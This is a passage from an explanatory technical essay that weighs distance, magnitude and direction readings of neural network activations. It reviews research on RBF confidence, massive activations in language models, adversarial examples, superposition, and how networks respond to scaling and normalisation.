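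Oursland accepts that most loss functions suit the magnitude reading. He also points out that if zero is the strongest signal, a classifier that outputs distances can't leave most of its outputs at zero. But the loss acts directly only on the logits, and the readout can reverse the sign of a hidden activation. Suppose a class's logit is 5 minus the activation of a distance unit. Activations of 1 and 4 then give logits of 4 and 1, so the smaller activation produces the larger logit. Oursland notes that such reversals hide which kind of measure a hidden unit has learned. He damaged his ReLU networks by clipping their activations, which is more direct evidence that large hidden values matter.

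### Confidence far from the data

Goodfellow and colleagues compared linear units with units that do measure distance from a point. A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds only near a centre μ. In their RBF network, the probability that a class is present is

p = exp((x − μ)ᵀ β (x − μ)),

where the matrix β must make the exponent negative everywhere except at μ. With β = −Σ⁻¹/2, the formula becomes exp(−D²/2), where D is the Mahalanobis distance from μ. The probability is then 1 at the centre, about 0.61 at D = 1 and about 0.01 at D = 3.

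They used the fast gradient sign method, again with ε = 0.25, to attack an RBF network without hidden layers. In a second test, they gave several classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier assigned any digit a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Error under attack (%) | Confidence under attack (%) | Error on noise (%) | Confidence in errors on noise (%) |
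|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | 99.9 | 79.3 | 59.8 | 70.8 |
| Maxout network | 89.4 | 97.6 | 98.35 | 92.8 |
| RBF network | 55.4 | 1.2 | 0 | no errors |

The attack still fooled the RBF network more than half the time. But the network's average confidence was only 1.2% on the images it got wrong, compared with 60.6% on clean test images.

The difference follows from the formulas. As an input moves away from the data along a straight line, each logit of a linear classifier changes at a constant rate, so the gaps between logits eventually grow without limit unless the rates are equal, and softmax gives one class a probability ever closer to 1. A ReLU network does the same once the input has crossed the last of its units' boundaries. In an RBF network, D grows along the line and the probability of every class falls towards zero. The noise images are far from the data. A typical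 one has a Euclidean length of 28, about three times that of an MNIST digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested adversarial images made for a maxout network on two other classifiers. When a softmax classifier without hidden layers and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An RBF network and the maxout network did so 54.3% of the time. In this respect the maxout network behaves more like a linear classifier than like a set of prototypes.

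This evidence counts against the view that a network has one prototype per class and loses confidence as an input moves away from all of them. It is much weaker evidence against the version of the distance reading that Oursland defends, because the activation of an Abs unit is a distance from a flat surface and grows without limit, just as a weighted sum does.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. If each logit is a negative distance, an input at distances of 50 and 60 from two prototypes is far from both, yet softmax gives the nearer class a probability of 99.995%. In the noise test, the maxout network's error rate fell from 98.35% to 68% when Goodfellow and colleagues replaced its softmax with a separate probability for each class. The RBF network differs from the others in both its units and its output layer, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

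### Very large activations in language models

If a large activation means a strong feature, the largest activations in a network should be especially informative. Language models provide an extreme case. They divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, which together form the hidden state. In this research, an "activation" is one of these numbers, not the output of a nonlinear function.

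Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations are far larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,557 and the median size is about 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations are massive. These always occupy the same two positions in a token's list of activations, and they appear only for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

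To find out what massive activations do, Sun and colleagues edited them in the layer where they first appear. They then measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when it predicts text better, and its accuracy on five standard tests. Setting the massive activations to zero raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut its accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. But when they set the massive activations to their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

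LLaMA2-7B depends on these massive activations, but they can be held constant. They resemble the bias b in w·x + b, which carries no information about the input even though removing it can ruin a classifier. The strength of a feature, by contrast, has to vary with the input. Replacing the activations with an average does preserve information about which tokens have them, and that depends on each token's position and type.

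A rescaling step helps explain why setting a number to zero and setting it to the average have such different effects. Before a layer processes a token's list of numbers, these models divide the list by its root-mean-square value. If a list has 4,096 numbers, one of them 2,000 and the rest 0.2, the large number becomes 64 and the others become 0.0064. If we double the large number to 4,000, it still becomes 64, and the others shrink to 0.0032. If we set it to zero, the others become 1, more than 150 times the original 0.0064, and the later layers receive a list unlike any they normally process.

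In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and replaced the contribution of whole tokens with precomputed vectors. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48, and its average accuracy on eight reasoning tests stayed at 62.44%. Mistral-7B lost about one point of accuracy.

Other models depend much less on their massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the two edits on a wide range of models. They put a start-of-text marker before each text, which Sun and colleagues did not do by default. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of the models.

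| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would perform worse when the values were set to zero. In these six models, replacing the values with their average works as well as keeping the originals, whether or not setting them to zero is harmful. The evidence that the values act as constants therefore covers more models than the evidence that models need them.

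These constant massive activations do seem to serve a function. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the computation that creates them in LLaMA3 8B also removed attention sinks, which are tokens that a model weights heavily regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when small language models were given a separate, protected channel for their answers, massive activations formed again inside that channel.

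But a model can learn to do without these large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different rescaling steps. One variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, and perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0. So a trained model may collapse when a value is removed, even if a slightly different design would never have produced that value.

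Some recent results support magnitude more. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single number in the input to one layer. The activations appear once this number is large enough, or in some models small enough, much as a threshold neuron fires.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the four largest activations in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Accuracy fell from 63.48% to 25.98%, and the share of predictions that an adversarial attack left unchanged fell from 59.38% to 1.95%. When they zeroed four random activations instead, these figures were 63.67% and 57.30%.

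Their explanation is that one dominant entry in x can put the input far from every unit's boundary at once, provided the other weights don't cancel its effect. The distance to a unit's boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, and when it is large for every unit, small perturbations rarely cross a boundary. The proof covers fully connected networks with ReLU units, but not attention or rescaling. In the experiment, zeroing a huge activation is a far larger change than zeroing a typical one. The experiment also has no condition that sets the large activations to their average values, so it can't show whether their variation matters.

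A defender of the distance reading can also use these findings. If a constant c feeds into a later unit with weight w, removing it shifts the unit's pre-activation by wc, apart from the effects of rescaling. This is a very large offset, which Oursland expects to do harm. But such a shift would harm any network that relies on its biases, whatever its activations mean. Fahradyan and colleagues also found more stability for inputs far from boundaries, while Oursland holds that the features that matter lie close to them.

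### The length of a representation

Magnitude might also matter for a whole layer. Let h be the vector of activations just before the readout. Apart from its bias, each logit is the product of the length of h, the length of that class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. A longer h in the same direction therefore gives larger logits and wider gaps between them. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) confirms that longer vectors go with larger logits and higher class probabilities.

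Length often correlates with familiarity as well, and researchers have used it to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. In *DAVIS* (2026), the mean, spread and maximum of most features were higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and the maximum separated the two groups better than the mean.

Cross-entropy may produce some of this pattern, because it favours large activations on the training data. But it can't explain the result in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018), which trained networks to align their output with a word vector for the correct label, using a loss that didn't depend on the output's length. The output vectors were still longer for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or out-of-distribution ones.

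The pattern has important exceptions. The natural out-of-distribution images tested in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tended to have longer feature vectors than images from ImageNet, the dataset the task was based on. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* measures familiarity by length, but notes that unrecognisable and adversarial images can also activate a network's filters.

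Even where length tracks confidence, it has little effect on which class gets the highest logit. Multiplying all the activations by the same factor barely changes the order of the logits, as in Oursland's scaling tests. The correlations therefore support magnitude as a measure of a network's confidence, but are much weaker evidence about what determines the class it predicts.

The distance reading may also have an answer here. According to *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near a single point, and an input's distance from that point indicates how familiar the input is. If the point lies near the origin, the length of h is approximately this distance. But this relation is the opposite of the one Oursland proposes, since familiar inputs are far from the reference point and that point is not a prototype of any class.

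Standard distance measures also depend on length. *Mahalanobis++* reports that halving the length of the feature vectors of out-of-distribution images made a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance accept all of them as in-distribution. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length before measuring the distance made detection much better.

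## The case that networks decide by direction

The distance and magnitude readings give different meanings to a hidden unit's value, but both treat it as meaningful on its own, whereas the direction reading does not. A layer with n units turns an input into a vector h of n activations, a point in n-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is a vector v with one entry per unit, and the product h·v measures how far h extends along it. If v has a 1 for one unit and a 0 for all the others, h·v is just that unit's activation. On the direction reading, these single-unit directions are no more informative than any others.

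### Random combinations of units

Szegedy and colleagues argued for this view in the paper that named adversarial examples. From images that a network had not trained on, they selected those that most activated a single unit. Then they drew a random direction v and selected the images with the largest h·v. In AlexNet, the top images for one unit showed white flowers, and those for another showed round green or yellow objects. The top images for random directions looked just as coherent. One set showed white dogs, and another showed dogs with brown heads. In a network trained on MNIST, the top images for both units and random directions showed digits with similar strokes. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole contains most of the meaningful information.

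This weakens the usual evidence for the magnitude reading. If a random mixture of units yields images as recognisable as those for a single unit, recognisable images are not evidence that the unit is a feature detector. The distance reading has the same problem. On that reading, a prototype is located where a unit's value reaches zero, but that location is arbitrary if the choice of the unit's axis is arbitrary.

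The readout gives a further reason for doubt, because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the vector h and every class's weight vector in the same way, their dot products stay the same, and so do the logits, even though the units' values change. The nonlinear function does depend on the axes, however. ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Since ReLU acts along the units' own axes, training may well align features with them.

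Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no numerical measure of how alike they were. The top images for a random direction might also resemble each other simply because of how the layer arranges images. If it places similar images close together, the images farthest out in any direction will tend to be neighbours. This would happen even for a direction that the later layers ignore. The result therefore shows that individual units aren't special in having recognisable top images, but it doesn't show that the network uses random directions in its decisions.

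### Attacks that transfer between networks

Adversarial perturbations offer a different kind of evidence, because the optimiser can change all the units at once. If an attack on one network also fools another network with different units, it must exploit something the two networks share, rather than only the peculiarities of the first network's units.

Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C have two hidden layers of 100 units, while B has layers of 123 and 456. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. The table shows their error rates on altered images, with the size of each alteration given as the root-mean-square change per pixel.

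| Change to the test images | Error of A (%) | Error of B (%) | Error of C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A, size 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Attack on B, size 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Attack on C, size 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Attack on A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Attack on B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Attack on C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
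| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The original attacks transfer poorly to other networks because each is the shortest change that the search can find to fool its target, which leaves the altered image only just across that network's boundary. When the changes are enlarged, they cause error rates of 22% to 50% in networks trained on entirely different images. Noise of the same size causes error rates below 3%. Size can't explain this gap, so the direction of the change must matter.

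A comparison across more varied classifiers is harder to interpret. A linear classifier with a heavy penalty on its weights misclassified 21.1% of the training images altered to fool a network with hidden layers. But it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered ones, so the result is not evidence that the alterations transferred.

### Useful patterns that people overlook

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile but useful patterns from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this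 test is non-robust.

In a simple example, inputs have two coordinates, which average (1, 0.2) for the class y = 1 and (−1, −0.2) for the other class. Within each class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. The second coordinate is more useful for predicting the class, because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. But it is non-robust, because an attacker who can move each input by 0.3 can reduce its average for y = 1 from 0.2 to −0.1, while the first coordinate's average falls only from 1 to 0.7.

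If both classes follow normal distributions, the best classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 20x₂. At the centre of the first class, this sum is 5. Lowering x₂ by 0.3 reduces the sum to −1, whereas lowering x₁ by the same amount reduces it only to 4.7.

An attack that reveals a sensitive direction does not rule out a description of the classifier in terms of distance. The classifier in the example assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearer in Mahalanobis distance, because its score is a quarter of the difference between the two squared distances. Ilyas and colleagues show that vulnerability in this setting comes from a mismatch between two measures of length. The attacker's limit is Euclidean, but the classifier's distance is in standard deviations, and a step of 0.3 along the narrow coordinate is three standard deviations.

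To test their proposal on real images, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They began with an adversarially trained network. In adversarial training, an attack alters the training images as the network learns, which makes the network rely on robust features. For each training image x, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the layer before the readout, then gave this new image the label of x. Any pattern that the robust network ignored should then come from the unrelated image and not help predict the label.

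They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table shows accuracy on the original test images, with attacks limited by their Euclidean length.

| Training | No attack (%) | Attack of length 0.25 (%) | Attack of length 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
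| Adversarial training on original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training on robust dataset | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training on control dataset | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from about 4% to 48%. The control shows that the rebuilding procedure does not itself make networks robust. Training on the new images still lost much of the original network's robustness, so the images did not isolate its features perfectly.

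The other experiment used only training images that look mislabelled to a person, such as a dog labelled as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each image, perturbed the image by at most 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it that class as its label. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

With targets chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In a stricter version of the experiment, the target was always the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible content would label every test image as the next class and get almost all of them wrong. The new network's accuracy was 43.7%, compared with about 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with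 next-class targets.

The new network had learned something that applies to ordinary images, and only the attacks could have linked the images to the correct classes. Ilyas and colleagues infer that standard networks use predictive patterns that people can't recognise, and that attacks work by altering these patterns. The claim about people needs some qualification, because *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed what label a computer would give an adversarial image, and their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images.

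These experiments identify directions in the space of images but provide much less evidence about hidden layers. When Ilyas and colleagues apply their definition to a deep network, they even treat the activations of the units before the readout as its features. The accuracies would be the same whether a network responded to a non-robust pattern through one unit or a combination of hundreds.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

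In *Robust Feature Leakage*, part of a discussion of these results in the journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) pointed out that attacks with random targets might leave faint traces of robust features in the images. Random labels have no relation to what an image shows, so if an attack makes every image labelled "cat" very slightly more like a cat in the ordinary sense, a network can learn from that.

To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. On the dataset with random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images. Goh compares this with 88%, which is the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger share of the accuracy than he suggests. On the dataset with fixed targets, his classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result on that dataset is therefore the better evidence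 for non-robust features.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that carry no useful feature. An ordinary attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class. He also required that ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still predict the correct class. This steers the search away from patterns that networks generally share.

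With a limit on Euclidean length, these attacks succeeded against the target network 99.3% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Ordinary attacks of the same size transferred 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on ordinary attacks classified 33.2% of normal test images correctly, compared with 2.8% for a network trained on his attacks. The second network assigned 70.8% of the images to the next class in the list, as one would expect if it had learned from the visible content.

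His figures for ordinary attacks also show how much the result depends on the type of attack. When he limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the perturbation's Euclidean length, the trained network gave the correct class for 23.7% of images and the next class for 40.4%, so visible content had more influence than the hidden patterns.

Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve the task and resist large attacks. But when he trained a deep network on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the training data, and became vulnerable because it memorised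 the wrong labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing faults such as overfitting will not eliminate adversarial examples. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their explanation of transfer, because the attacks that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing useful. In their original paper, they had trained five types of network on the mislabelled images and found that the types that learned most were also the easiest to fool with transferred attacks.

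A successful attack may have altered a useful pattern in the image or merely exploited a quirk of one network. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can test the altered images on other networks or train a new network on them.

### More features than dimensions

Another explanation of adversarial examples does concern the inside of the network. Suppose that a layer represents each feature by a direction, so that its activations are

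h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ,

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's strength. This is still a magnitude reading in one sense, because a larger aᵢ means more of the feature. But the magnitude belongs to a direction instead of a unit.

A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than n features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but the features then interfere with each other. When the network computes the score of feature j as vⱼ·h, it gets aⱼ plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between their directions. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once, as on most ordinary inputs. An attacker can slightly activate many features, in a combination that ordinary inputs rarely produce, so that the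 contributions add up.

A case with three features in two dimensions shows how this works. Let the directions be

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, 0.71).

An input that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, gives h = (1, 0). The three scores are 1, 0 and 0.71, so the first feature wins. The third scores 0.71 only because it overlaps with the first. Pushing h by 0.5 along v₂, the direction of the second feature, changes the scores to 1, 0.5 and 1.06. The third feature now wins, and the second still has the lowest score.

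With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, a push of any length along v₂ would leave the third feature's score at zero. In the crowded version, the directions overlap, so a push along v₂ can produce a wrong answer. The overlap also reduces the length of the shortest push in any direction that makes the third feature overtake the first, from 0.71 to 0.38.

### Testing the interference account

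Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended earlier toy models by Elhage and co-workers, in which a small network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When features are rarely active, the network packs in more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on data with different levels of feature activity and found that vulnerability to attack generally increased with superposition, except for one marked dip where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

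The relation also held in reverse, with adversarial training reducing superposition. In one pair of networks, the one trained without it had about twice the average interference. Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions of the network more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial training could make activations easier to reconstruct in some other way, though they could not think of one. They also had no way to change superposition in a real network and test the effect on its robustness.

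Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) examined the mechanism in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a revised version of a study from October 2025. In their toy task, an input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and computes k logits from them. Because this rule is explicit, Stevinson and colleagues could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

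Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let wₛ and wₜ be the readout weights of the original class and the target class. The change of a given length that most favours the target is then proportional to

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

Attacks found by a gradient-based search closely matched this prediction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0. This is weaker support than it appears, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, so a gradient-based search should find it in any linear network, with or without superposition.

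It is more informative that the attacks disappeared when the layer had room for every class. With m equal to k, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack for different degrees of crowding:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 2 dimensions (%) | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
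| Accuracy with 5 dimensions (%) | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

More classes could by themselves make a task more fragile, but the table provides a rough control for this. Accuracy is 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. In the example with three features, an attack that moves h from v₁ towards v₂ does not change the third score, because v₃ overlaps equally with both. If v₃ were (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same attack would lower the third score sharply. Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that networks with the same numbers of dimensions and features can respond differently to attack.

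Feature directions also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between directions are the same in both, and so is the best attack, even though individual units may have completely different values. In the toy task, how similarly networks arranged their features depended on the data. When the pieces of evidence were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred.

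To test whether this applies to image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that turns a truck into a car also changes the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. They compared each attack's effect on these bystander classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that change each pixel by at most 2/255.

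| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy without attack (%) | 57.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with an inserted layer of width 20 to 0.34 with one of width 100. Two other types of network showed the same trend. The trend also appeared without an inserted layer when a stronger penalty on large weights made the network use fewer dimensions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

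These correlations show that overlaps predict the side effects of an attack, but not that overlaps make the attack possible. All ten scores are weighted sums of the numbers in the narrow layer, so any movement towards one class must shift the other classes' scores according to their overlaps with it.

The last row of the table is a problem for the stronger claim that crowding in this layer was the main cause of vulnerability. The average overlap fell to a fifth of its original value, yet accuracy under attack barely improved. Accuracy under attack actually fell, from 20% to 15%, when measured as a share of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack. Stevinson and colleagues present the steady accuracy under attack as evidence that low capacity is not the cause, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width. But it is equally evidence against crowding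 as the main cause.

Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in networks with plenty of capacity that weakness may not be superposition. They draw their insights mainly from simplified models, and they study classes with known labels. To extend the work to earlier layers, researchers would first have to discover which features those layers contain.

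Stevinson and colleagues also found an exception in a vision transformer that was pretrained on millions of other images and reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random between training runs. The researchers suggest that the shared arrangement in weaker networks reflects which classes those networks tend to confuse.

### Where the two accounts disagree

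Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to patterns in the data. On the interference account, the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. The accounts therefore differ on what should happen when the network's internal arrangement changes but the data don't. The toy task results favour interference, since giving the network more room removed the attacks. The vision transformer results don't, but the experiment left overlaps in earlier layers unchanged, and these might explain why the transformers remained vulnerable.

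The two explanations also predict different results for transfer between networks that perform equally well but arrange their features differently. If attacks alter useful patterns in the data, they should still transfer as long as both networks use those patterns. If attacks depend on overlaps between features, transfer should largely fail, as it did in the toy task with independent evidence. The pretrained vision transformers, whose feature arrangements vary, would be a good way to test this on real images.

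Training on mislabelled images separates the accounts less clearly. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. If so, a new network could also learn from the attacks. Ilyas and colleagues improved robustness by changing only the data, but a network with fewer useful patterns to learn might also need less superposition.

Some adversarial examples don't easily fit either account. Nakkiran's black and white images contain one obvious feature, which is robust, and a deep network has more than enough dimensions to represent it. Small perturbations also fooled the linear MNIST classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, even though those classifiers had only ten class directions in a 784-dimensional pixel space, so the directions didn't have to overlap.

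## Whether distance and magnitude predict different results

Oursland treats his perturbation experiment as a way to decide between two theories. If a network decides by magnitude, scaling its activations should hurt its performance, and if it decides by distance, moving its units' boundaries should hurt it. But both theories predict the same result for scaling, so scaling can't distinguish between them.

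### What scaling does to a decision

For any positive number s, ReLU(su) = s·ReLU(u) and |su| = s|u|. When an experimenter multiplies all the pre-activations by s, the activations therefore change by the same factor, and the logit of a class with readout weights v and bias c becomes

s(v·h) + c.

Let a be the winning class's value of v·h minus a rival's, and let b be the winning class's bias minus the rival's. The winner's lead is a + b before scaling and sa + b afterwards. If the readout has no biases, the scaled lead is sa, which has the same sign for every positive s, so no decision can change. The proof works for any ReLU or Abs network, whether its activations are distances or feature strengths.

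With biases, scaling the activations can change some decisions. Suppose the activations add 5 to the winner's lead over its rival and the biases subtract 0.2. The winner then loses once the scale factor s falls below 0.2/5 = 0.04. Scaling up can reverse a decision only if the biases outweighed the activations before scaling, which should be rare in a classifier that gets its information from the activations. As s approaches zero, the network assigns every input to the class with the largest bias.

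If Oursland's perturbation layer worked as he describes, the readout's biases must account for the whole drop in accuracy at 1% scaling. The ReLU networks still had 97.33% accuracy at 5% scaling, which suggests that the biases are small compared with the activations' contribution. The Abs networks lost less accuracy. Their training loss was also lower (0.0047, against 0.0610 for the ReLU networks), so the biases probably had larger margins to overcome.

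In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with and without biases and tested them on images multiplied by different factors. The table shows the classifiers' accuracies.

| Dataset and network | With biases, scale 1 (%) | Scale 0.25 (%) | Scale 0.1 (%) | Scale 0.01 (%) | Without biases, any scale tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 | 16.34 | 88.27 |
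| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 89.10 | 67.10 | 24.16 | 10.00 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 | 1.01 | 67.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 0.21 | 73.82 |

The networks without biases were almost as accurate as those with biases, and scaling had no effect on them, even at a factor of 0.0001. Scaling reduced the accuracy of the networks with biases to about what giving every image the same label would achieve. They did worse than Oursland's networks at the same scale, perhaps because Geng and colleagues scaled the input, which lets the hidden units' biases dominate as well as the readout's.

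Oursland argues that doubling a strong signal should make it stronger, and that if only the relative values of units matter, this suggests a distance metric. Doubling does make the signal stronger, but it also doubles the signals for the other classes, so their order stays the same. A network of feature detectors without readout biases would therefore pass the scaling test perfectly.

### Normalisation and scale

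Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which make them similarly insensitive. For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's unit values from each value and divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each unit then applies its own learned scale and shift. According to *Layer Normalization* (2016), rescaling a single input does not change the model's prediction.

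Layer normalisation cancels scaling exactly only if ε is zero. *Power law graph attention* (2026) shows that multiplying the values by c has the same effect as replacing ε with ε/c². If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.000001, scaling to 1% raises the effective ε to 0.01, which shrinks the normalised values by about half a percent. Adding the same constant to every value has no effect, whatever ε is. An experimenter who added such an offset just before layer normalisation would therefore see no change in the output, even in a network designed to measure distances. Oursland's offsets depend on each unit's range, so layer normalisation would not generally remove them.

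The variant in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. It removes a scaling factor shared by the whole layer, but not separate factors for individual units, and it does not generally remove shifts.

Batch normalisation works on one unit at a time, using the mean and variance of its values over a batch of inputs. During training it removes any positive factor applied to the whole batch, provided that ε is negligible, as *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes. After training, the mean and variance are fixed, and the layer only multiplies by a constant and adds another, as *Uniformly convex neural networks and non-stationary iterated network Tikhonov (iNETT) method* (2022) points out. If m and σ are the fixed mean and standard deviation, and γ and β the learned scale and shift, scaling the input to this layer gives

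γ(su − m)/σ + β = s(γu/σ) + (β − γm/σ).

Like the scaled logit, this has one term that grows with s and one that does not. Batch normalisation therefore does not protect a trained network against scaling, and Geng and colleagues had to remove or replace it to make their networks exactly insensitive to scale.

### Two networks that react alike

Offsets change decisions, but they can do so under either reading. The two networks below are invented for illustration.

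The magnitude network has two ReLU units that detect features, with activations h₁ and h₂ that range from 0 to 10. The logit is h₁ for class A and 2h₂ for class B. An input with h = (3, 1) has logits of 3 and 2, so the network classifies it as A.

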